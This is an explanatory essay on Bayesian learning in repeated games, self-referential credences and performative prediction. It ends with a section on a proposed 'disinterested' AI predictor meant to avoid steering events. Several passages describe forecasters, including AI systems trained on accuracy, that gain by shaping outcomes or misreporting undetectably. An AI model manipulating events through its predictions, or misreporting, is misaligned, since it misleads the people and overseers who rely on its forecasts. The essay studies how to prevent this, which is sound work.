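Each player always picks the option she thinks the other is less likely to choose, so she expects to earn a little over one half each round. But the players match in every round, so neither ever earns anything. The starting weights differ by a non-integer, so the totals never tie.

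Each player is right that the other chooses A half the time, but wrong to think that the rounds are independent. If the other were tossing a fair coin, 100 rounds of perfect alternation would have a probability below one in 10³⁰. But none of the hypotheses she started with includes a pattern. The program that considered the wrong chances for a coin failed in the same way, except that its beliefs had no effect on how the coin landed, whereas the players' own learning produces the alternation.

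Adding the hypothesis that the other player alternates wouldn't help if both players did it. Each would predict that the other will choose A next, so both would choose B. Any two players who follow the same deterministic rule and have seen the same history will make the same choice.

To avoid matching, the players need to differ in some way or choose partly at random. If one player started with the weights reversed, the two would make different choices in the first round and every round after it. Alternatively, each could toss a coin to choose after a match and repeat their last choice after a success. After the first match, they would have an even chance of success in each round until they succeeded, so they would lose two rounds in all on average.

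### A grain of truth

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer found a condition under which Bayesian players do learn to play well together. Each player's beliefs must contain a grain of truth, which means they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other player is actually using.

The players repeat one game forever and see each other's actions. Each knows her own payoffs and maximises her expected utility, giving less weight to later rounds. If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, then with probability 1 their play eventually comes as close as we like to the play of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing her strategy alone.

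The proof relies on the merging of opinions theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If an agent's prior assigns positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive, her probabilities for the whole future converge to the true ones as evidence comes in.

For example, suppose the grain of truth is 0.001, meaning that the player starts with that credence in the other's actual strategy. Whenever her overall forecast is worse than that strategy's forecast, her credence in the strategy tends to rise. It can't rise above 1, so it can grow by a factor of at most 1,000. If she gives an action a probability of 0.5 when its true probability is 0.9, the natural logarithm of her credence in the true strategy rises by 0.37 on average. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so on average she can make errors this large in fewer than 19 rounds.

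Once both players predict well, equilibrium follows. Each chooses the best response to what she expects the other to do, and her expectations are nearly right, so her choice is close to the best response to what he actually does. She may still be wrong about how he would have reacted to moves she never made. The theorem therefore concerns how the players act, and doesn't imply that they learn each other's full strategies.

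The players who always match have priors without a grain of truth. These priors are spread smoothly over the fixed random processes, so they give probability 0 to endless alternation.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Kalai and Lehrer where the condition holds. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. For example, each might earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other player earns 0.

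Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until their opponent defects, and then defect forever. If she is fairly sure that he will first defect in round 10, and she cares enough about later rounds, her best plan is to cooperate through round 8 and defect from round 9. This is the kind of plan he considers possible, and the same is true of either player's best response, whatever their credences about when the other will defect.

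### Evil twins and exact ties

It is easy to guarantee a grain of truth by assuming that the players already know each other's equilibrium strategies, but then they have nothing to learn. Nachbar asks whether their beliefs could be much broader. He proves that, for a large class of repeated games, no beliefs meet all of these conditions:

- **Learnability.** If the other player uses any strategy she considers possible, her forecasts become accurate.
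- **Consistency.** Each player has a best response, or nearly one, among the strategies that the other considers possible.
- **Diversity.** The players consider similar ranges of strategies. These include simple variants of one another, such as a strategy with A and B swapped, and a deterministic counterpart for each random strategy.

The proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin. In the game where players want to differ, the evil twin of a deterministic strategy is an exact copy. Suppose he thinks she might use strategy S. By diversity, she thinks he might use S too. If he did, she would learn to predict him, see that they would keep matching, and want to abandon S. So she wouldn't be willing to follow S in every situation she considers possible. The same is true of every other deterministic strategy he thinks she might use, and Nachbar extends the argument to random ones. Therefore, if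 she chooses well, she is using a strategy he has ruled out.

The players who treated each other as fixed random processes were in this position. Nachbar compares them to two people who are each certain of being more sophisticated than the other. Broadening their beliefs to include every strategy with limited memory, or every strategy a computer program could carry out, doesn't solve the problem.

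Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that learnability is too strong a requirement. In this game, a player who copies her hurts himself as much as he hurts her, so he won't copy her if both can predict each other and both choose well. She therefore doesn't need to be able to learn that pattern of play. The players only need to be able to learn the play that results from their own best choices. The pair with reversed starting weights can do this. She always chooses A and he always chooses B, so each is right to think that the other follows a fixed rule.

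This lets Bayesian learning work in many games where the players gain by coordinating. It helps much less in matching pennies, where one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, because playing well in that game means exploiting an opponent you can predict.

In a single round of matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal chances. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 how hard this is for Bayesian players to learn. Someone who maximises expected utility will choose at random only if her options are exactly equally good. Foster and Young add a small random amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous range, so an exact tie has probability 0. Each player then has a single best choice in every round. If both players learned to predict each other's choices, the one who was going to lose would choose differently.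 So for almost all such payoffs, the players don't learn to predict each other, and their play doesn't approach equilibrium.

### An oracle that can answer at random

Suppose each player is a computer program that predicts the other by running the other's code. The first program simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so neither finishes. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way around this, called a reflective oracle.

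In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program couldn't settle by itself. A program can ask a reflective oracle whether some program will output A with a probability above p, even if that program also consults the oracle. If the true probability is above p, the oracle answers yes, and if it is below p, the oracle answers no. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. (Some programs may never produce an output, and the oracle then fills in the missing probability.)

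The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output A with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle answered yes with probability 0.7, the program would output A with probability 0.3, so the oracle should have answered no. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes with probability 1/2. The program then outputs A with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle is free to answer at random.

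Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to build a broad set of strategies with a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues give a fuller version, which works as follows:

1. List all the strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. The list includes every computable strategy.
2. Give each strategy a positive weight, and use the weighted average as a player's belief about each opponent. A program with the oracle can calculate this average.
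3. To find the best response, ask the oracle which action has the higher expected value. If the values are equal, the oracle may choose at random.

A program with the oracle can therefore carry out the best response. This strategy is already on the list, so the other players give it positive probability.

This doesn't conflict with Nachbar's theorem, because the set doesn't satisfy his diversity condition. The set contains a random strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of whatever the t-th program on a list of all programs would do. Every deterministic strategy in the set is the strategy of some program on that list, so in some round it takes an action that the random strategy never takes. The random strategy therefore has no deterministic counterpart.

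Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either. The payoffs have to be computable, so nobody can adjust them by an arbitrary real number, and the oracle's answers can make the expected values exactly equal.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that in any known, computable repeated game, Bayesian players with these beliefs come close to equilibrium play, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In matching pennies, if the players care almost only about the current round, they eventually choose heads or tails with nearly equal probability.

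Another of their results covers players who don't know what game they are in, or even that there are other players. Ordinary Bayesian players can fail here, because someone who believes that an option is dangerous may never try it and so never find out that she is wrong. The players in this result use Thompson sampling instead. Each draws a hypothesis at random according to her current credences, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. The probability that each player is within any chosen margin of a best response then tends to 1. Leike and his co-authors proved an earlier version of this result in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues say that their paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

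No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, but for at least one such oracle, a program can produce estimates that converge to the oracle's answers. The players' strategies are therefore computable in the limit, though nobody can tell how accurate the estimates are at any given time.

A more serious limitation is that all the players have to use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they can lead to different equilibria. In the game where players want to differ, suppose her oracle predicts that she will choose A and he will choose B, while his predicts the reverse. Both will choose A and earn nothing. A shared oracle in effect selects an equilibrium for every game in advance, which is a large part of what the players were supposed to learn. Wyeth and colleagues accept that this assumption is hard to justify for people, but suggest it might suit members of one culture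 or the parts of a single mind.

### Players who predict themselves

So far, each player has predicted the others but not herself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies players who have credences about whole universes, including their own future actions. Such a player can treat her own choice as evidence about what similar players will choose.

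In a prisoner's dilemma played once against a copy of yourself, with the same payoffs as before, you earn 1 more by defecting whatever the copy does. But if r is the probability that the copy makes the same choice as you, Jeffrey's formula gives cooperating an expected value of 2r and defecting r + 3(1 − r), or 3 − 2r, so cooperating is better if r is above 3/4. The players in this theory reason this way, as evidential decision theory recommends, so they can cooperate where causal decision theorists would defect.

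These players' beliefs connect their own acts with other players' acts, so Nash equilibrium no longer correctly describes the policies they settle on. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each player's policy is the best response to her own beliefs, including her beliefs about how similar the others are to her. They prove that players with a grain of truth come close to such an equilibrium. They then use reflective oracles to construct players who have a grain of truth and still consider every computable universe possible. These players give simpler universes more weight, and a universe with similar players takes less code to describe, so from the start they expect others to be somewhat like them.

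Spohn anticipated this idea in one of his later papers, where he defined an equilibrium that allows mutual cooperation even in a single prisoner's dilemma. He recognised that it seems to require each player's act to cause the other's, and he spent most of the paper trying to make sense of this. Anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem will have the same worry about Meulemans and colleagues' players.

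Similarity doesn't always help, either. In the game where players want to differ, a player facing an exact copy of herself would conclude that A and B are both worth 0, because the copy will make the same choice. She can expect to earn 1/2 only if the two of them toss separate coins.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

A player may notice something about her opponent even if she cannot describe him fully. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed letting hypotheses be incomplete, so that they restrict what can happen without giving everything a probability. Formally, each incomplete hypothesis is a set of probability assignments, like an imprecise credence, and the agent can spread ordinary credences over several such hypotheses.

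For example, suppose his choices in odd rounds come from a process too complicated for her to model, but in each even round he repeats the choice he has just made. An incomplete hypothesis can include the repetition and leave the odd rounds unspecified. She then earns 1 in every even round by choosing the opposite of his previous choice. In the odd rounds she can toss a coin, which earns 1/2 on average whatever he does. She needs a true hypothesis about only part of his behaviour, not a grain of truth in the usual sense.

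She has no probabilities for the odd rounds, so she can't maximise expected utility in the ordinary way. She could instead use worst-case choice and pick the policy whose lowest possible expected payoff is highest. Kosoy's original proposal uses regret, the difference between what a policy earns and what the best policy would have earned. The agent chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

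Both rules lead to the coin toss in the odd rounds, but they often disagree. Suppose she can take 10 cents or a ticket that pays $1 with a completely unknown probability. In the worst case the ticket pays nothing, so under worst-case choice she takes the 10 cents. But if the ticket is certain to pay, taking the 10 cents has a regret of 90 cents. She minimises her largest possible regret by taking the ticket with probability 0.9, which keeps it to 9 cents.

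The difference matters even more for learning. Suppose a cook can buy eggs from two grocers and doesn't know what proportion of either's eggs are good. In the worst case both sell only rotten eggs, so every policy is equally bad. Worst-case choice therefore gives her no reason to prefer the grocer with the better record. If she wants to limit her regret, she has a reason to try both grocers and then buy mostly from the better one.

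One drawback is that she has to fix her whole policy at the start, because updating and then applying the regret rule again can lead to different choices. Kosoy hoped this approach would lead to guarantees about games, but the original proposal contains no proofs of them.

### Who commits first?

Updateless agents also choose a policy based on their prior and keep to it. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Abram Demski argues that this makes sense for one agent with one prior but leaves several such agents without a way to coordinate.

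The game of chicken shows the problem. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Say each earns 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver earns 1 and the other earns 4. An updateless driver earns 4 against someone who knows her policy and simply responds to it, because she commits to going straight and he swerves. But two updateless drivers each want to commit first, and if both commit to going straight, they crash.

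Each driver wants to choose a policy before the other does, but also wants to understand how the other will respond to it. Demski describes the result as a race to make the most uninformed decision. Choosing a policy is harder than choosing an act, and drivers who race to choose first have less time to do it.

A single agent can avoid this when she coordinates with herself. In Omega's coin toss, the person who pays after tails and the person who collects after heads have the same prior, so they can follow the same plan. Two different agents usually have similar opinions only because they have learned about the same world. If each goes back to what she believed before learning anything, we have no reason to expect them to agree.

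In most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium, they learn by repeating the game, either in reality or in imagination. An updateless agent who refuses to learn before choosing a policy gives up this source of information. Repetition at least lets players find out which equilibrium they are heading for, but it isn't a complete solution, because repeated games can have a huge range of equilibria, including very bad ones.

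One reader replied that no strategy is best against every opponent, so it is unreasonable to fault updateless decision theory for failing to supply one. Another pointed out that if players aim for different equilibria, the best strategy depends on whom you meet. Demski agreed, but answered that a single agent has no strategy that is best in every environment either. She can still say which strategy is best given her uncertainty, and he finds no equally satisfying account for games.

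The first reader also thought that game theory needs no special account of reasoning. It applies to the side-blotched lizard, whose three mating types may not reason at all, and it sets limits that no decision theory can overcome. These limits are a good reason not to expect cooperation in every game, but they don't help a driver decide what to expect from the car in front of her.

Readers also debated whether an agent can lose by thinking more. One described a program that predicts the outcome of each of its choices and picks the best. Another imagined playing chicken against it when it has enough computing power to simulate her. She would go straight, because the program would predict this and swerve. The program's defender accepted that a person could win this way, so being able to predict an opponent can be a weakness if the opponent knows about it.

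Demski still thinks agents should be updateless about empirical facts and suggests that they might learn to be updateless instead of starting from a fixed prior. He says it is unclear whether this would help them coordinate.

His argument is more convincing for some games than others. The players who kept matching could have adopted, before the first round, the policy of tossing a coin after each match. That policy works against a copy of itself and against someone who never changes his choice. Chicken has no policy like this. A driver who swerves for anyone committed to going straight gives other people a reason to commit, and a driver who never swerves will crash into anyone with the same policy.

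## What happens when an agent's beliefs change the facts?

A driver in a game of chicken faces an opponent who responds to what she thinks. Beliefs can also change the facts without an opponent. A patient's confidence can help her recover, and a sound bank may fail because people expect it to and withdraw their money. Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, concludes that Bayesian probability suits only facts that don't influence the agent and that she doesn't influence.

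### A node in a network

Garrabrant pictures the world as a network, with an arrow from one fact to another wherever the first helps determine the second. The agent is one of the nodes. A fact is in her past if a chain of arrows leads from it to her, and in her future if a chain leads from her to it. If no chain runs either way, he calls the fact space-like separated from her. The term comes from relativity, where it describes two events too far apart for light to travel from one to the other in the time between them.

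"Past" and "future" here refer to influence, not dates. Even if the cook's egg went bad last week, that event is space-like separated from her until some effect of it reaches her. The Sun's expansion billions of years from now is also space-like separated from her, because nothing she believes will affect it.

On this view the agent observes her past, so she doesn't need probabilities for it. She controls her future, though not always in ways she would like. Garrabrant leaves the future out because the accuracy argument for coherence assumes that the agent's credences don't affect which world is actual.

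Critics objected that people, including detectives and historians, are often uncertain about the past. For example, if someone tosses a coin in front of you and covers it, you know that it landed but not which way up. Garrabrant answered that such a fact has two parts. You observed that the coin landed, but which side is up has had no effect on you, so that part counts as space-like separated.

That deals with the covered coin, but Garrabrant admits that he can't always make the split cleanly. Suppose someone chooses a coin's bias at random and tosses the coin many times while you watch. The bias influenced every toss you saw, so it is in your past, but you still don't know it. This is a serious exception, because estimating a bias from tosses is one of the most common uses of Bayesian statistics. The exception doesn't affect what he says about the future, because your beliefs about the bias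 won't change it.

A Bayesian can include herself in her model of the world, as another critic suggested, and she may then be able to work out what would happen if she had any given credence. But she still has to decide which credence to have, and the usual reason for choosing the most accurate one can fail.

### A forecast that moves its own event

Suppose a newspaper's forecaster publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run this week, and readers react to the forecast in a way that makes the chance of a run 0.2 + 0.6p. The forecast is accurate if it equals the chance it produces. Solving p = 0.2 + 0.6p gives p = 0.5 as the only accurate forecast.

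The newspaper pays her according to squared error, which is a proper scoring rule when reports have no influence. There is a run with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, and her error is then (1 − p)². Otherwise it is p². Her expected error is

(0.2 + 0.6p)(1 − p)² + (0.8 − 0.6p)p² = 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p²

This is highest at p = 0.5, so the accurate report gets the worst expected score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) splits the error into two parts, which shows why. The first part is the squared gap between the report and the chance, and the second is the chance times 1 minus the chance, which measures how unpredictable the event is.

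| Report | Chance of a run | Squared gap | Unpredictability | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

When a forecast has no influence on the outcome, the unpredictability is fixed, and the forecaster can only improve her score by closing the gap. John McCarthy explicitly assumed no such influence in a 1956 paper on scoring rules. The newspaper's forecaster can also improve her score by making the bank's fate easier to predict, and here that raises her score more than being accurate would.

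A weaker influence produces a smaller error. If the chance is 0.56 + 0.2p, the accurate report is 0.7, but her best report is about 0.77, which makes the chance about 0.71. In this kind of example, her best report differs from the chance by the slope (here 0.2) times the report's distance from 1/2, unless her best report is 0 or 1.

Forecasts that influence what they predict are called performative. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that changing the scoring rule doesn't generally solve the problem. A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best policy when reports have no influence. For every such rule, they find cases where exactly one report would be accurate but another report scores better. If the relationship between report and chance is drawn at random from a suitably smooth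 distribution, an accurate report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never the best one. This is because a small move away from an accurate report loses almost no score through inaccuracy, but usually changes the event's predictability roughly in proportion to the size of the move.

For events with two outcomes, we can design scoring rules that keep the forecaster's best report as close to accurate as we like, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. But these rules penalise some mistakes vastly more than others. A forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake when the probability is near 2/3 and a few cents when it is near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error as small as we like.

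They also simulated 948 random, simple linear relationships with five outcomes, using squared error. The straight-line distance between the best report and the probabilities it produced was 0.10 on average. Because the relationships were so simple, this figure is only a rough guide to the size of such errors in practice.

A forecast may also have several accurate values. In a bank-run example from the same paper, reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate. If we score that example by squared error, the best report is that a run is certain. That report helps cause a run, making its chance about 0.95, and has an expected error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for accurately reporting 0.1.

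### Ways to make forecasters accurate again

One remedy is to stop rewarding the forecaster for her influence. At each step, she treats the chance produced by her last report as fixed and chooses the report that scores best against it. In the first example, she starts with a report of 1, moves to 0.8, then 0.68, then 0.608, and approaches 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market also ends up close to an accurate forecast if each trader has little effect on the price.

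This makes her accurate, but it doesn't ensure a good result when there are several accurate reports. In the example with three, she ends at 0.1 if she starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 if she starts above it, so her first guess determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

A forecaster can sometimes avoid the difficulty by making conditional forecasts. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that orders social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above 1/2. In their simplified example, many infections are certain without distancing, and distancing is certain to prevent them, so no unconditional forecast can be right. But a forecaster can predict many infections without distancing and few with it, and both predictions are correct whatever the government does.

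Scoring forecasts for accuracy can still reward lying when the forecasts affect which option is chosen. Suppose one option has a 0.5 chance of success and another has a 0.25 chance, and a manager always picks the option with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25. If she claims that the first option's chance is only 0.2, the manager picks the second, and her expected error falls to about 0.19. The manager never tries the first option, so the forecaster's lie about it goes undetected.

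Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general. The manager could instead pay her according to how well the chosen option turns out, which gives her a reason to recommend the better one. If outcomes repeat, he could also estimate how unpredictable the event was and score her only on the squared gap. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model where the user can audit predictions.

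### A sentence about your own credence

Some facts depend on a credence so abruptly that no credence is accurate. Let L be the sentence "You assign this sentence a probability below 1/2". If your credence in L is below 1/2, L is true, so your credence should be 1. If it is 1/2 or more, L is false, so your credence should be 0. An agent who knows her own credences therefore can't settle on any credence in L. Philosophers call this the Probabilistic Liar, after the sentence "This sentence is false".

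Michael Caie argued in 2013 that accuracy can favour incoherent credences in such cases. Adding the squared errors for L and not-L shows why.

| Credences in L and not-L | Truth of L | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.75 | True | 1.125 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | False | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 1 | False | 0.25 |

No coherent pair has an error below 0.5. If x is the credence in L, a coherent pair's error is 2x² when x is at least 1/2, and 2(1 − x)² when x is lower. The last pair in the table is incoherent, because it adds up to 1.5, but its error is half that of the best coherent pair.

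Joyce's theorem still implies that some coherent pair is more accurate than 0.5 and 1 in each world taken separately. One such pair is 0.25 and 0.75. Its error is 0.125 rather than 0.25 if L is false, and 1.125 rather than 1.25 if L is true. But an agent who switched to it would make L true, and her error would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. Caie thinks she should assess each pair of credences only in the worlds that could be actual if she had them.

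Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-referential probability*, suggests that the agent should instead use her current credences to judge the alternatives. An agent with credence 0.5 in both L and not-L expects an error of 0.5 if she keeps those credences, and 0.75 if she raises her credence in not-L to 1. She therefore has no reason to become incoherent. However, her credence of 0.5 makes L false, and she can work this out.

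A bookmaker who knows her credence in L can also make her lose money. If it is below 1/2, he can buy from her, for less than $50, a ticket that is certain to pay him $100. If it is 1/2 or more, he can sell her a worthless ticket for at least $50. Campbell-Moore suggests that she shouldn't bet according to her credences here. Bowen (2021) argues in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* that she should suspend judgement about L to avoid taking on a credence she can't defend.

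Logical inductors handle a related series of sentences without becoming exploitable. Let the nth sentence be "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If the price on day n were repeatedly well below 50 cents, those sentences would be true, and a trader could keep buying shares that later pay $1. If it were repeatedly well above 50 cents, a trader could profit by selling. The price on day n therefore approaches 50 cents as n grows. A trader can't use the bookmaker's strategy of switching from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, because traders' orders have to vary continuously with the price.

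Garrabrant and colleagues also consider a sentence that is true if the inductor's price for it on a later day is below 50 cents. The inductor gives this sentence a very low probability today, conditional on the later price being exactly 50 cents. The probability is about 0.5 conditional on the later price being extremely close to 50 cents, because the sentence could then be true or false. The inductor can therefore trust its later prices in general while allowing for paradoxical cases. Garrabrant suggests that its ability to handle such sentences may be why logical induction doesn't seem entirely Bayesian.

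### Rewards for believing

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described several cases in which an agent's credences affect the facts they are about. In one, Alice hopes for a promotion, but her boss prefers people who lack confidence. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. Only a credence of 0.5 matches her chance, and it also has the lowest expected squared error, so accuracy is a good guide to what she should believe.

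In another example, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Whatever credence he adopts will match his chance of success, so his evidence doesn't favour one over another. Certainty that he will make it and certainty that he will fall both have an expected error of 0. He has a reason to prefer the first because he wants to survive, but the two are equally accurate.

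*Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* describes Greaves's most troublesome case, in which Emily is walking in a garden and can see a child playing in front of her. More children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is 0, they will all come out. If it is 1, they will roll a die and come out only if the result is even.

Suppose there are ten of them. If Emily believes what she sees, her best credence that each will come out is 1/2, so her total squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, her error on that belief is 1, but she can correctly predict that all ten will come out, so her total error is only 1. So if she should aim for the most accurate set of beliefs she can bring about, she should be certain that there is no child in front of her, even though she can plainly see one.

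Most people think this would be irrational. The natural reply is that the children are offering her a bribe, which gives her a reason to want the false belief, or to take a pill that would produce it, but no evidence that it is true. The same would hold if they offered her money.

We can build this reply into the measure of accuracy by judging every option from Emily's present credences, as Campbell-Moore does for L. Emily is certain that there is a child in front of her and has credence 1/2 that each of the others will come out. The bribed beliefs then have an expected error of 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, and her present ones have 2.5, so she refuses the bribe. The forecaster who treated the chance as fixed followed the same rule.

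This rule gives the right answer about Emily, but it doesn't help an agent decide what to believe when several credences are stable or none are. Bob, for example, would be satisfied with any credence he had. Greaves found that a version of causal decision theory applied to beliefs gave sensible answers in most of her cases, but that no theory she considered matched people's intuitions in all of them.

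### Predicting your own choice

An agent's own acts are the clearest examples of facts that she controls. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a theory of decision shouldn't include probabilities for the acts she is choosing between, and Isaac Levi agreed. Their claim is only about the choice she is making now, and they didn't object to predicting what she will do later. For example, a woman deciding whether to buy biscuits can reasonably ask how likely she is to eat them all tonight.

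One of their arguments concerns bets. Suppose a woman values an evening at home at $7 and an evening at the beach at $5, and plans to stay at home. A ticket that pays $10 if she goes to the beach is worth up to $8 to her, because she could then go and get $15 in total value instead of $7. A ticket that pays $10 if she stays at home is worth up to $10. If we read these prices as credences, she has credence 0.8 that she will go and credence 1 that she won't. But she is not confused about her plans, because each ticket gives her a new reason to do what it pays for.

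Levi also argued that self-prediction would make deliberation pointless. If an agent knows that she is rational and which option is best, she can be certain that she won't choose any of the others. On his view, the others are then no longer options for her, and all she can conclude from the theory is that she should choose the one act that is left.

James Joyce and Alan Hájek defend credences about one's own acts. Being certain that you won't do something doesn't make you unable to do it, so the woman could still go to the beach if she wanted to. The argument about bets would also rule out too much, since someone may be 90% sure that she won't bet on anything today, although accepting a bet on this would make it false. Joyce also thinks such credences are useful. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent's credence that she will take one box affects how likely she thinks it is that the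 million is there.

Joyce and Hájek seem right that people can have these credences. If the woman is 90% confident that she will stay at home, her credence that she will go out should be 10%. But before she has decided, she will be right whether she becomes confident that she will go to the beach or that she will stay, as long as this confidence is part of deciding to do so. Like Bob at the chasm, she can't choose between the two beliefs by asking which is more accurate, and has to ask which she would prefer.

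### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The same problem arises for AI systems that make predictions. If developers reward a system for the accuracy of its published forecasts, they may be training it to make events more predictable. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a way to train an approximately Bayesian predictor that has no stake in the effects of its predictions.

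The proposed system has three stages:

1. **Preparing the data.** Software labels most texts as claims that somebody made. "The bank is sound" becomes "the bank's chairman said that the bank is sound". The predictor can then estimate whether the bank really is sound, instead of learning to repeat what people say about it.
2. **Training.** The predictor learns to approximate the credences that a Bayesian would have after conditioning a fixed prior on a fixed set of data. Nothing that happens because of its published predictions may affect the training or help developers choose between versions of it. If they later observe such effects, they may add them as ordinary data for a new training run.
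3. **Use.** A separate program decides what to publish. Before it does, it asks the predictor how likely the publication is to cause certain serious harms, and it withholds an answer if the risk is too high.

Bengio and colleagues call the second requirement consequence-invariance. A predictor that meets it can still forecast the effects of its own forecasts. In the newspaper example, the program could query the predictor for the probability of a run if it published 0, 0.5 or 1. The predictor would return 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, each of which is an ordinary conditional forecast. The program would then publish 0.5 because that figure remains true once people have read it.

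When several forecasts would be accurate, like the three in the bank-run example, the program chooses among them using explicit rules that people can inspect. One rule could be to publish 0.1 rather than 0.9, because fewer people would lose their savings. If no forecast would be accurate, the program can publish one that comes as close as possible. The system can still influence events, but people decide in advance how it should do so.

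This removes the direct incentive to steer events. But a predictor might still be dangerous by accident, so Bengio and colleagues give a bound on the probability of ending up with one:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ R × C

R is the largest proportion of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training makes some more likely than others. C is the largest factor by which training could raise that proportion. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

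They argue that R is small because the harms they consider would require the predictor to repeatedly underestimate the danger in ways that fit together. They argue that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so training could favour dangerous predictors only through an accidental correlation. These arguments are plausible, but the theorem doesn't show that either number is small. C could be large if a hidden tendency happened to go with low training error.

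The proposal also assumes that the prior and the data are neutral, and that the software can reliably separate facts from claims. Bengio and colleagues specify what this software must do but don't provide a finished algorithm. They measure safety by the credences an ideal Bayesian would have given the same data, so the guarantee doesn't cover dangers that the data give no reason to expect. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or several such predictors affecting one another.

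Developers would also have to follow the training rule after release. Suppose they published forecasts from several versions, each for a different but similar bank, and kept the version with the smallest error. They would tend to favour the one that announced that a run was certain, even if they had trained every version without feedback from the world.
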